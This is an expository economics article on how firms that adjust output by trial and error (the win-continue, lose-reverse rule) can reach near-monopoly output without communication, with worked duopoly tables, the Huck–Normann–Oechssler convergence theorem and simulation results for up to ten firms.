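# Tacit collusion among firms that adjust output by trial and error

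## Oligopoly, its benchmark outcomes and what counts as tacit collusion

An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers. Each is large enough for its decisions to move the market price, so what one firm earns depends partly on what the others do. Economists since Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published a mathematical treatment in 1838, have asked where the price settles there. It could fall to the cost of production, as it would with many small sellers, or stay as high as a single seller would set it.

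Firms can reach the top of that range by forming a cartel. They can also reach it, or come close to it, without agreement or communication, which economists call tacit collusion. In the usual explanation, each firm keeps its price up because it expects the others to retaliate if it does not. Tacit collusion can also arise without any threat of retaliation, when firms follow the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, also called trial-and-error learning. Each firm changes its output a little, continues in the same direction if its profit rose, and reverses if its profit fell. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, proved that two firms with identical costs that both follow this rule end up with a combined output close to a monopolist's, although neither needs to know that the other exists.

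### Three benchmark outputs

The model has n firms that sell the same product. Inverse demand gives the price P at which buyers will take exactly the total output Q. Its simplest form is a straight line, P = a − bQ, where a is the price at which demand falls to zero and b is the amount by which the price falls for each additional unit of output. Every firm pays the same constant cost c per unit, so c is also its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that makes q units earns a profit of (P − c)q.

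Competitive output is the total at which price equals marginal cost. Setting a − bQ equal to c gives

Q = (a − c)/b.

At that point no firm earns more than its costs. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) calls a firm's share of this output the Walrasian quantity and defines it as what a firm would choose if it ignored its own effect on the market price.

A monopolist does not ignore that effect. One more unit brings in P − c, but it also lowers the price by b on all Q units, so the monopolist stops expanding when a − bQ − c equals bQ. Monopoly output, the total that maximises the firms' joint profit, is therefore

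Q = (a − c)/(2b),

half the competitive output.

Cournot's case lies between the two. Each firm counts the fall in price, but only on the units it sells itself. If its rivals together produce S, its profit is (a − b(q + S) − c)q, and this is largest where a − c − bS − 2bq = 0, which is another way of writing P − c = bq. Since all firms face the same price and the same cost, all must choose the same q. Putting S = (n − 1)q into the condition gives q = (a − c)/((n + 1)b) for each firm and a total of

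Q = n(a − c)/((n + 1)b).

At Cournot output, no firm can raise its profit by changing its own output alone. Cournot output is therefore the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which firms play only once. The formula gives monopoly output when n = 1 and approaches competitive output as n grows.

A duopoly, a market with two firms, makes this concrete. Let P = 120 − Q and let production cost nothing.

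| Benchmark | Total output | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly output | 60 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Cournot output | 80 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Competitive output | 120 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The word "competitive" has two meanings in this literature. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, uses "competitive prices" only for those of the one-shot equilibrium, which in this duopoly means a price of 40, well above cost. "Competitive output" in the table has the older textbook meaning, the output at which price equals marginal cost. A "supracompetitive" price is defined by the first meaning, as any price above the one-shot equilibrium price of 40, however it came about.

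### Why joint restraint does not hold in a single round

Both firms prefer the first row of the table to the second, but at 30 units each, either could earn more by expanding alone. If one firm expands to 31 units while the other stays at 30, the price falls to 59 and the expanding firm's profit rises from 1,800 to 1,829. Its most profitable output against a rival producing 30 is 45 units, which lowers the price to 45 and raises its profit to 2,025. The rival's profit then falls from 1,800 to 1,350.

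The structure is easier to see if each firm can choose only two outputs, 30 or 40. Each entry is the profit of the firm whose choice labels the row.

| | Rival produces 30 | Rival produces 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm produces 30 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Firm produces 40 | 2,000 | 1,600 |

Each firm earns more by producing 40 whatever its rival does, but when both produce 40, each earns 1,600 instead of the 1,800 it would earn if both held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, map Cournot competition with straight-line demand into that form and show that a firm gains more by expanding when its rival is holding back. In the table, expanding adds 200 to a firm's profit if the rival holds back and 100 if the rival has already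 expanded.

Actual markets and simulations rarely land exactly on a benchmark, so it helps to have a scale. The collusion index measures how far output has moved from the Cournot level towards the monopoly level:

collusion index = (Cournot output − actual output) / (Cournot output − monopoly output).

The measure is 0 at Cournot output and 1 at monopoly output. For the duopoly it is (80 − Q)/20, where Q is total output, so 70 units gives 0.5 and the competitive output of 120 gives −2.

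Researchers who study price-setting firms build the index from measures other than output. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses prices, which give the same index as output when demand is a straight line, because price changes are then proportional to output changes. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses joint profit, which gives a different index. At 70 units, the duopoly's output has moved half the distance between the benchmarks, but its joint profit of 3,500 is three quarters of the way from 3,200 to 3,600. Profit changes little near its peak, so firms get most of the gain from their first cuts in output. An index of 0.75 in one study may therefore describe the same market as 0.5 in another.

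None of these versions measures how the firms divide the total. If one produces 20 and the other 40, output is still 60 and the index is 1, but the smaller firm earns 1,200, less than it would at Cournot output. Huck and his co-authors count such a split as collusive because they define a collusive outcome as any point on the Pareto frontier, where one firm can gain only at another's expense. Their theorem yields maximum joint profit only when the firms have identical costs.

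### Agreement, threats, and high prices with neither

In explicit collusion, firms tell each other which outcome they want and how they mean to keep to it. Harrington and Zhao define tacit collusion as coordination without such express communication. They give the example of two petrol stations half a mile apart on the same street. Each manager might raise the price and hope that the other follows, but the first to do so can lose many sales. They cite research from Quebec in which charging two cents a litre more than other stations for a few hours could cut a station's sales for the day by 35 to 50 per cent. Each manager therefore has reason to wait for the other, and in their model the two may wait for ever even when both are willing to cooperate.

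What holds the high price in place once firms have reached it? The standard answer comes from repeated play. A firm that expands today gains today, but its rivals can respond tomorrow. In the simplest scheme, the grim trigger, every firm keeps to the joint-profit output as long as all the others have done so, and reverts to Cournot output permanently after any breach. In the duopoly a firm then compares 1,800 in every period with 2,025 once and 1,600 in every period afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period. Restraint pays if

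1,800/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,025 + 1,600δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 225/425, or about 0.53. That corresponds to an interest rate of 89 per cent per period, so firms that meet every week or every month pass easily. More firms make it harder. In the version with price competition that Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, work through for the European Commission, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.67 with three, because each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks while the prize for undercutting everyone else grows.

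A punishment deters a firm from deviating only if it would cost the firm more than the deviation brings in, and only if the other firms would want to carry it out. Permanent reversion to Cournot output always meets the second condition, because no firm can do better by changing its output alone once the others have reverted. Some punishments are harsher, such as a short price war below cost followed by a return to high prices. Ivaldi and colleagues mention Compagnie Maritime Belge, a case in which shipping lines allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to run head to head against a particular competitor. They concede that the theory identifies many outcomes that threats could support but explains little about how firms settle on one of them without talking.

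Some economists define collusion by the threat that sustains it. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines it as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for deviating. High prices alone do not meet this definition, since firms could lobby a government for a legal minimum price and sell at supracompetitive prices with no collusive arrangement between them, as Harrington notes. Competition law applies another test, since courts chiefly ask whether the firms agreed.

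In the remaining cases, prices are high even though firms have no agreement and are not deterring one another. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls this "spurious" collusion and reserves "genuine" for prices sustained by punishment, a distinction it presents as the general view among economists. Its example is a pair of pricing algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish a rival because they cannot react to its past price. Prices still settled well above cost when the algorithms began with inflated estimates of what every price would earn. When they explored at random instead, prices fell to about the lowest profitable level. The high prices arose because the algorithms had not learned that undercutting would raise their profits.

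The duopoly shows why the distinction matters. Suppose there are two pairs of firms, and in both pairs each firm produces 30 units at a price of 60. In the first pair, a firm that tries 45 units has its profit cut to 1,600 from the next period on, and returns to 30 units if it can. In the second pair, the only result of the same change is an extra 225 in profit per period for as long as the rival keeps its output at 30. The second arrangement lasts only while neither firm tries a higher output, or while something in the way the firms learn keeps drawing them back to 30 units, and a better-designed firm might break it.

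Buyers, however, pay 60 in both markets. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study independent learning algorithms that consider only current profit. They find that these algorithms can drift into long spells of cooperation because errors in their estimates become correlated. They call this collusion even though it involves no reward, punishment or intent. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), also applies the term to the mere finding that learning algorithms can produce prices above the one-shot equilibrium. Within the traditional theory, Ivaldi and colleagues explain that tacit collusion gets its name because its outcome resembles a cartel's. This lends some support to the usage, though they do not draw that conclusion.

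Hartline objects on different grounds. In his view, collusion requires choices by at least two parties, each of whom had a reasonable alternative. He considers a market in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and the other learns its best response. Prices end up high, but the second seller has only done what any competent seller would do against unchanging demand, so he regards the outcome as non-competitive but not collusive. The win-continue, lose-reverse rule is hard to classify under this definition. Against rivals that hold their output fixed, a firm following the rule gradually reaches its best response and so passes Hartline's minimum test for a good pricing algorithm. But when two such firms compete, they approach monopoly output, and neither faces the unchanging demand on which his argument depends.

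The strict definition is also hard to apply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms that appeared to retaliate. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the earlier level. Yet the most profitable deviation against each partner yielded an average gain of 17.5 per cent, so the apparent retaliation did not deter deviation. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, in a paper summarised in the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026), question whether such algorithms act autonomously. They argue that competitors would have to commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, from the same moment, which suggests an explicit agreement.

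It seems best to keep the description of an outcome separate from its explanation. A pair of firms that produces 60 units has reached a cartel's result, but one cannot tell from the outputs alone whether threats keep it there.

### What an adaptive firm knows, and where familiar learning rules lead

Threats require firms that watch their rivals and care about the future. A myopic adaptive firm does neither. It looks only at current profit (myopic) and changes its behaviour in response to results (adaptive). In the model of Huck and colleagues, the firm knows how much it produced in the last two periods and whether its profit rose or fell between them. It does not know the demand curve, its own cost function, or its rivals' costs or outputs, and it need not realise that it is playing a game. Because it cannot see what its rivals produce, it cannot detect a breach of collusion or punish one.

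Real managers know more than that about their competitors, but probably less about demand than textbook firms do. Kimbrough and Murphy (2009), in *Learning to Collude Tacitly on Production Levels by Oligopolistic Agents*, make this point from the management literature, which treats numerical estimates of how customers respond to price as unreliable and, on their reading, advises managers to explore rather than optimise. Rules of thumb are therefore worth studying, and economists have worked out what outcomes several of them lead to.

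Under best-reply learning, each firm chooses the output that would have been most profitable against its rivals' last outputs. If the two firms in the duopoly start at 30 units each, both move to 45, then to 37.5, then to 41.25, and the swings shrink towards 40, the Cournot output. Output does not always converge, though. With three firms and the same demand curve, Cournot output is 30 each, but firms that start at 20 all move to 40, then back to 20, and so on indefinitely. Ding and colleagues rule out such cycles by assuming that in any period some firms leave their output unchanged.

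Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that imitation leads instead to competitive output. If identical firms copy whichever output earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally make a mistake, the market spends almost all its time at that output in the long run. Suppose both duopolists are producing 40 and one mistakenly raises its output to 50. The price falls to 30, and the firm producing 50 earns 1,500 while the other earns 1,200. Both earn less than before, but the smaller firm copies the larger because the larger earned more. The same step can repeat until each produces 60 and the price is zero. If one firm then cuts back to 50, the price rises to 10, but that firm earns 500 while its rival earns 600, so the rival does not copy it. Imitators compare their profits with each other's and overlook that larger outputs lower the price for everyone.

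Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, found that in theory the slightest difference in costs overturns this result. Every outcome in which the firms choose the same output then recurs some of the time. In their experiments with people, however, competitive output remained a good predictor. Ding and colleagues let firms switch between best reply and imitation according to which has earned more. All firms end up using the same rule, and both Cournot and competitive output persist in the long run. If firms err as often in choosing a rule as in choosing an output, a range of equal outputs also persists. With two firms, the lowest output in that range is Cournot output, so the range does not include the monopoly level, which is lower.

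Gradient learning is the process most similar to trial and error. The firm works out how a small change in its own output would affect its profit if its rivals' outputs stayed fixed, then moves in the profitable direction. At 30 units each, profit rises at a rate of 30 per extra unit, so both firms expand, and this rate falls to zero only at 40 units each. Huck and colleagues list gradient learning and best reply among the many processes that lead to Cournot output whenever they converge. But gradient learning requires much more information than trial and error, since the firm must know the slope of its own profit. A firm following the win-continue, lose-reverse rule must infer that slope from its last two results, even though its rival was also changing output, and in the duopoly this makes total output settle at about 60 units instead of 80.

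## The adjustment rule and why it takes two firms to monopoly output

A firm that follows the win-continue, lose-reverse rule has to remember four numbers: its last two outputs and the profit it earned at each. In the discrete version of the rule, which Huck and colleagues set out in 2000, the firm chooses from a grid of evenly spaced outputs, 0, h, 2h, 3h and so on, and moves by one grid point per period. All firms move at the same time. If q(t) is the firm's output in period t and π(t) its profit, then

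q(t+1) = max{0, q(t) + h·s(t)},

where the direction s(t) is

s(t) = sign of [q(t) − q(t−1)] × sign of [π(t) − π(t−1)].

If output and profit last moved in the same direction, the product is positive and the firm raises output next. If they moved in opposite directions, the firm cuts output. The maximum in the first line only keeps output from falling below zero.

If either output or profit did not change, the product is zero and gives no direction, so the firm chooses at random whether to raise output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Martin (2014) programmed the rule in *Agent-based models of Cournot oligopoly* and found that firms get stuck without this random choice. A firm that once left its output unchanged would have an output change of zero, and so would never change its output again. Firms would also get stuck wherever small changes in output don't affect profit. For example, in the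 duopoly with P = 120 − Q and no costs, if two firms produce 70 units each, the price is zero, and one unit more or less doesn't change either firm's profit.

Huck and colleagues add a small probability that, in any period, a firm ignores its results and picks a direction at random, either by mistake or to experiment. They leave the first outputs and directions arbitrary because firms have no results to go on at the start. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2014) draw the starting outputs at random in *WC-LR-Cournot*, a program anyone can use to run the rule.

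Huck and colleagues suggest that firms move only one grid point at a time because the costs of adjustment may rise more than in proportion to the size of the change. Caution also makes sense for a firm that knows neither demand nor its own costs. The win-continue, lose-reverse rule uses only the firm's own experience, so the firm need not know what it would have earned at an output it never tried. In learning direction theory, an earlier idea of Reinhard Selten and Joachim Buchta, people move instead towards whatever would have been a better choice. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) point out in *From Imitation to Collusion* that this requires counterfactual knowledge.

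### Working the rule by hand

Suppose both firms in the duopoly start at the Cournot output of 40 units each and change output by one unit at a time. If both happen to cut output first, each sells 39 units at a price of 42 and earns 1,638 instead of 1,600. Since both earned more after cutting, both cut again.

| Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 39 | 42 | 1,638 |
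| 38 | 44 | 1,672 |
| 35 | 50 | 1,750 |
| 32 | 56 | 1,792 |
| 31 | 58 | 1,798 |
| 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| 29 | 62 | 1,798 |

If only one firm had cut its output, it would have sold 39 units at a price of 41, earned 1,599 and immediately reversed the cut. When both firms cut together, the cuts keep raising their profits until each produces 30 units, which adds up to the monopoly output.

The firms do not stop at 30 each, because under the rule a firm can recognise a maximum only by passing it. Each cuts its output to 29 and loses 2 in profit, so both reverse direction. Returning to 30 raises profit, so both continue to 31, where profit falls and they reverse again. Each firm's output then repeats the sequence 29, 30, 31, 30 indefinitely, with its profit between 1,798 and 1,800 and its average output exactly 30. Huck and colleagues found that this lockstep cycle was typical in their simulations,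 though more complicated ones occur.

If both firms first raise output to 41 units each, the price is 38 and each firm's profit falls to 1,558, so both reverse direction on the next step. Profit rises as they cut output to 40 units each, so they continue to 39. The firms therefore do not settle at Cournot output when they move together.

It remains to see what happens when the firms start in opposite directions, firm 1 up and firm 2 down.

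| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 | firm 1 up, firm 2 down |
| 1 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 1,640 | 1,560 | both up |
| 2 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 1,596 | 1,520 | both down |
| 3 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 1,640 | 1,560 | both down |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 1,680 | 1,596 | both down |
| 12 | 32 | 30 | 58 | 1,856 | 1,740 | both down |
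| 13 | 31 | 29 | 60 | 1,860 | 1,740 | firm 1 down, firm 2 draws |

In period 1 total output is still 80, so the price stays at 40. Firm 1 sells one more unit and gains 40, while firm 2 sells one fewer and loses 40. Firm 1 therefore keeps increasing output and firm 2 reverses, so both expand in period 2. This lowers the price and both profits, so both firms reverse and contract together from period 3. Starting in opposite directions has delayed them by two periods. In period 13 firm 2's profit is the same as in the period before (30 × 58 = 29 × 60), so it chooses its next step at random. If it steps up, both firms produce 30 units in period 14 and enter the lockstep cycle.

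This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, as long as the price is above cost. If one firm raises output and the other cuts it by the same amount, the price stays the same and the firm that cut output earns less. That firm then reverses direction while the other continues, so both expand in the next period. Standish and Keen (2011), in *Rationality in the Theory of the Firm*, go through the same three openings for two firms with identical constant marginal costs and conclude that Cournot output is unstable when both firms contract together. They regard the rule as the rational one for a firm that cannot predict market output and can only assume that tomorrow will resemble today.

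Standish and Keen also note an exception when the steps differ in size. If the expanding firm's step is large enough, the price drops so far that both firms' profits fall, and both reverse their steps and return to their starting outputs. In the duopoly, this requires one firm to add seven units while the other cuts one.

### How firms of different size become level

Two firms that start with equal outputs and adjust in step behave like one firm, so they unsurprisingly reach monopoly output. It is less obvious why firms with different outputs also reach it. According to Friedman and colleagues, the smaller firm reverses direction first when both are contracting, and the larger firm does so when both are expanding, which closes the gap between their outputs in either case.

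When both firms cut output by one unit, the price rises by 2. A firm selling q units at price P loses P on the unit it withdraws and gains 2 on each of the q − 1 units it still sells, so it gains from the joint cut only if q − 1 is more than P/2. As the firms contract together, P/2 rises and both outputs fall. The joint cut stops benefiting the smaller firm first because it has fewer units to sell at the higher price, so it starts to expand while the larger firm is still contracting.

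Suppose firm 1 starts at 50 units and firm 2 at 29, well away from Cournot output, and both step down. Both firms' profits rise for four periods. In the fifth, firm 2's profit slips from 1,225 to 1,224, so it starts raising output. A zigzag follows, and the table shows some of the points where firm 2 turns upwards.

| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Gap | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit |
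|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 29 | 21 | 41 | 2,050 | 1,189 |
| 5 | 45 | 24 | 21 | 51 | 2,295 | 1,224 |
| 16 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 55 | 2,200 | 1,375 |
| 23 | 37 | 26 | 11 | 57 | 2,109 | 1,482 |
| 30 | 34 | 27 | 7 | 59 | 2,006 | 1,593 |
| 37 | 31 | 28 | 3 | 61 | 1,891 | 1,708 |
| 39 | 31 | 30 | 1 | 59 | 1,829 | 1,770 |

Between periods 16 and 23, for instance, the two firms' outputs are 39 and 26, 40 and 27, 39 and 28, 40 and 29, then 39 and 28, 38 and 27, and 37 and 26. Firm 1's output barely changes while firm 2's rises, then both fall together, and the gap is 4 units smaller than before. Total output is between 59 and 71 from the fifth period onwards, so the market gets most of the way to monopoly output quickly and the firms spend the remaining time evening out their shares. From period 39 they repeat a six-period cycle in which each produces between 29 and 32 units. Their outputs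 are never equal, because the gap began as an odd number and only changes by 2 at a time.

Firm 1 earned 2,295 in period 5 but ends up with about 1,800, even though at every step it repeated output changes that had raised its profit and reversed those that had not. It compares its profit only with the previous period's, so it cannot detect that it is worse off than it was thirty periods earlier. The rule raises the firms' combined profit from 3,239 at the start to nearly 3,600, but does not ensure that each firm gains.

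The firms end up with equal outputs only because their steps are equal. When Huck and colleagues gave one firm a step twice as large as the others', total output still converged to the monopoly level, but that firm produced twice as much as any other. A duopoly in which firm 1 moves by two units and firm 2 by one shows why. When both firms move in the same direction, the price changes by 3. Firm 1 then reverses direction approximately where 2P = 3q₁, and firm 2 approximately where P = 3q₂. Adding the two conditions gives P = Q, which with this demand curve means a total output of 60, split 40 and 20. The smaller firm is worse off than at Cournot output. Huck and colleagues' explanation is that a firm with a double step affects the market like two firms that always move together.

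Firms' moves can also become aligned for reasons other than the rule. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, observe that players who match each other's choices align their moves, which makes the rule work faster for those who follow it.

### The duopoly theorem

Huck and colleagues proved that, from any starting point and for a wide class of demand and cost curves, two firms that follow the rule and occasionally err will converge to outputs on the Pareto frontier. If the firms have identical cost functions, those outputs maximize their joint profit.

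The model's assumptions are mild. Price falls as total output rises, and the demand curve does not flatten too fast, meaning that p′ + 2p″Q is negative, where p′ is the slope of inverse demand and p″ is that slope's rate of change. A straight-line demand curve always meets this condition because its p″ is zero. Each firm's marginal cost is positive and never falls as it produces more. At some finite output, price falls to the marginal cost of a firm's first unit. Each firm's monopoly price exceeds the other's lowest marginal cost, so neither can have the market to itself.

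The condition on demand excludes some familiar cases, including the curve on which buyers spend the same sum whatever the price. Friedman and colleagues used that curve in their laboratory markets, so the theorem does not strictly apply to those markets, though the argument about which firm turns first is the same.

"Converges" also needs a definition, since the firms never stop changing their output. Huck and colleagues let the probability of an error shrink towards zero and look at which outputs still occur. The process converges to a point if all these outputs lie within a distance of that point proportional to the step h. With steps of one unit, the firms in the duopoly stay within a unit or two of 30, and with steps of a hundredth of a unit they would stay within a few hundredths.

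The proof is built on what happens to a firm's profit when both firms expand together. For small steps, firm i's profit changes at the rate

p + 2qᵢp′ − Cᵢ′

per unit that each firm adds, where Cᵢ′ is firm i's marginal cost. The firm sells the extra unit at p and pays Cᵢ′ to make it, and because two extra units reach the market, the price of everything it sells falls by twice the slope. Huck and colleagues call the line on which this rate is zero the firm's improvement frontier:

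p + 2qᵢp′ = Cᵢ′.

A firm below its frontier gains when both firms expand, and a firm above it gains when both contract. The condition for Cournot output is the same, except with qᵢp′ instead of 2qᵢp′, because a Cournot firm counts only the price effect of its own unit.

In the duopoly, p′ is −1 and cost is zero, so firm 1's frontier is 120 − q₁ − q₂ = 2q₁, or q₂ = 120 − 3q₁. Firm 2's frontier is q₁ = 120 − 3q₂. The lines cross once, where each firm produces 30 units. With identical costs, the crossing is always at equal outputs, so 2qᵢ equals Q. The frontier condition then becomes p + Qp′ = C′, which is the condition for a monopolist's output.

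The frontiers divide the plane of possible output pairs into regions, and in each region the last pair of moves determines the next. Where the price is above both firms' marginal costs, the transitions are these:

| Position | After both expanded | After opposed moves | After both contracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms below their frontiers | both expand | both expand | both expand |
| Both firms above their frontiers | both contract | both expand | both contract |
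| Only the larger firm above its frontier | larger contracts, smaller expands | both expand | larger contracts, smaller expands |

(The description "larger" fits firms with identical costs. With different costs, the firm above its frontier need not be the one with more output.)

The first row means that output rises whenever it is low. In the second row, after the firms move in opposite directions, both expand once and then contract for as long as they stay in that region. In the third row, the larger firm contracts and then expands while the smaller expands twice, which produces the zigzag that carries the pair towards the region where both contract. The larger firm never expands while the smaller contracts in any row of the table, so the rule itself never widens the gap between them.

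At very high outputs, the price can be below a firm's marginal cost. That firm then loses money on every unit and always cuts its output next. All these movements lead towards the point where the two frontiers cross. This point is a sink, meaning that nearby outputs move towards it.

Huck and colleagues show that when firms have identical and constant marginal costs, as in the duopoly, they can reach monopoly output without making errors, because the crossing is the only place where outputs can end up. Martin's simulations fit this result. He ran such a duopoly 200 times for 3,000 periods each, with no errors and with random draws only to break ties. In every run, total output over the last thousand periods averaged exactly the monopoly level, 97.5 units in his market. The firms took 1,200 to 1,500 periods on average to settle, since they began at random outputs of up to 400 units and moved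 by half a unit at a time.

With other cost functions, the frontiers and the lines on which price equals marginal cost can cross at up to three further points, and the firms could circle one of these forever. Huck and colleagues show that these points are saddles, which attract outputs from some directions and repel them in others. An occasional random step is enough to push the firms off a saddle and into the region from which they move to the sink. After a random step near the sink, the firms return to it. As random steps become rarer, the process therefore spends almost all its time close to the sink.

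Rare errors of this kind are very different from disturbances that change a firm's profit every period. The proof also covers only two firms that move simultaneously, and Huck and colleagues rely on simulations for larger numbers of firms.

### When the firms' costs differ

When costs are unequal, the firms' frontiers still cross at a point on the Pareto frontier, but the firms no longer maximise their joint profit. Suppose firm 1 in the duopoly still has zero cost and firm 2 has a cost of 24 per unit. Firm 1's frontier is P = 2q₁ and firm 2's is P − 24 = 2q₂. Together with the demand curve, these give outputs of 33 for firm 1 and 21 for firm 2, and a price of 66.

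| | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot output | 48 | 24 | 48 | 2,304 | 576 | 2,880 |
| Outcome of the rule | 33 | 21 | 66 | 2,178 | 882 | 3,060 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |

A cartel whose members could share profits would close the high-cost firm and let the low-cost firm supply everything. Under the rule, the high-cost firm keeps more than a third of the market because each firm's margin over cost on the frontiers equals twice its output, so a cost difference of 24 separates the firms' outputs by only 12 units. At Cournot output, the margin equals the firm's output, and the same cost difference separates them by 24 units.

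Firm 1 earns 126 less than at Cournot output and would be unlikely to agree to these terms without a payment in return. Buyers pay more than they would if firm 1 were a monopolist. Here, "collusive" means that the pair is on the Pareto frontier, not that both firms gain.

### From the first version to the published article

In the first of the paper's several versions, from November 1998, Huck and colleagues already had the theorem and most of the simulations. They also reported a variant of the adjustment rule in which the size and direction of a firm's step equal its last change in profit divided by its last change in output, so that the firm moves further where profit is steeper. They approximated this variant by a pair of differential equations, solved these numerically for linear and quadratic demand and costs, and found convergence to Cournot output rather than monopoly output.

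The 2000 version omits the variant, and there is reason to be wary of it, because its equations multiply the rival's effect on a firm's profit by the rival's change in output, while the ratio requires the rival's change divided by the firm's own. For firms that move in lockstep, that quotient is 1, and the ratio in the duopoly then reaches zero at 30 units each, not 40. The 2000 version keeps another variant, in which the rule still sets the direction but the size of the step varies with the ratio of the last two profits. This variant also led to a collusive outcome.

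*Through Trial and Error to Collusion*, the published article by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), concentrates on continuous time, in which firms adjust their output smoothly instead of jumping between grid points once a period. Martin quotes their explanation that this version "lends itself to a much more elegant presentation and analysis". The abstract no longer has firms moving "by one unit", and it describes the process as converging to the joint-profit maximum, where the earlier abstracts referred only to "a collusive outcome". In the discrete version, that stronger result holds for firms with identical costs. Martin returned to the discrete version for his own work because a computer simulation has to proceed in steps, as do firms that set their output weekly or monthly.

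## How the number of firms and the starting point change the outcome

In a textbook oligopoly, more firms mean more output and a lower price. If P = 120 − Q and production costs nothing, total Cournot output rises from 80 units with two firms to 90 with three and about 109 with ten, while a monopoly would produce 60. Firms that follow the win-continue, lose-reverse rule tend towards a total of 60 units, regardless of how many firms there are.

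The duopoly's improvement frontiers extend easily to n firms. Suppose all of them add one small unit of output at once. The price falls by nb, so firm i gains only while its margin, P − c, is larger than nbqᵢ, the revenue it loses on the output it already sells. Joint moves stop paying for all the firms at the same point if P − c = nbqᵢ for each of them. Adding up these n conditions and dividing by n gives

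P − c = bQ,

which is the condition for a monopolist's output. The number of firms has dropped out.

This identifies where the firms would end up but does not prove that they get there, because they may not all move together. They soon do if they start from Cournot output, at least when there are three firms. Suppose each produces 30 units, and two then cut by one unit while the third expands by one. The price rises to 31. The two that cut earn 899 instead of 900 and reverse direction, while the third earns 961 and continues, so all three expand in the next period. That lowers every firm's profit, so from the third period all three cut together until their total output is 59. If two expand and one cuts at the start, all three begin cutting together in the fifth period.

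### Simulations with two to ten firms

Huck and colleagues simulated the rule with up to ten firms that started at random outputs. All the runs with identical firms ended close to monopoly output, and those with unequal costs ended on the Pareto frontier. The simulations covered three kinds of market: straight-line demand with constant marginal cost, straight-line demand with rising marginal cost, and curved demand with constant marginal cost. Firms changed their output by 0.001 per period, and competitive output in the first kind of market was 1. In every period, each firm had a 1-in-500 chance of ignoring its results and choosing at random whether to go up, go down or stay. In the 1998 version, each firm instead had a 1-in-500 chance of doing the opposite of what the rule prescribed, and the results were the same.

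With more than two firms, some runs without these errors ended in limit cycles, in which the firms repeat a sequence of outputs far from the efficient outcome. Huck and colleagues counted such cycles across 10,000 runs with random starts, straight-line demand and constant marginal cost.

| Number of firms | Runs that got stuck (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 7.34 |
| 6 | 7.64 |
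| 7 | 11.59 |
| 8 | 12.70 |
| 9 | 17.84 |
| 10 | 20.16 |

They had expected the increase, since more firms create more of the points around which outputs can circle, but they do not explain why the percentage hardly changes between three and four firms, or between five and six. Each firm could start with an output of up to 1, which is the competitive output of the whole market, so ten firms together would typically have started at about five times competitive output. The 20 per cent figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often ten firms would get stuck if they started near Cournot output.

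Three firms can block one another in a way that two cannot. For example, in the same market, P = 120 − Q, one firm starts at 20 units and the other two at 40. Firms 1 and 3 first raise their output by one step, and firm 2 lowers its output by one step.

| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Firm 3 output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | 39 | 41 | 19 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
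| 3 | 19 | 41 | 39 | 21 |
| 4 | 20 | 42 | 38 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 44 | 20 | 62 | 20 | 18 |
| 52 | 12 | 54 | 12 | 42 |

Firms 2 and 3 keep moving in opposite directions, so their combined output stays at 80. Firm 1's profit then depends only on its own moves, and its output hovers around 20 units, which is its best reply to 80. Total output stays close to 100, above the Cournot output of 90. Every four periods, firm 2's output rises by two units and firm 3's falls by two. By period 40 firm 3 is as small as firm 1, and these two start to move in step. In period 44 all three firms expand together, which lowers all their profits, and they then begin to contract together. Total output drifts down to 60 as their shares even out.

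This detour ends without any firm making an error. Firms in a limit cycle would stay in it until one of them erred by making a random move, but in a large group that would not take long. If each of ten firms errs once in 500 periods, one of them errs about every 50 periods.

### Step sizes and market shares

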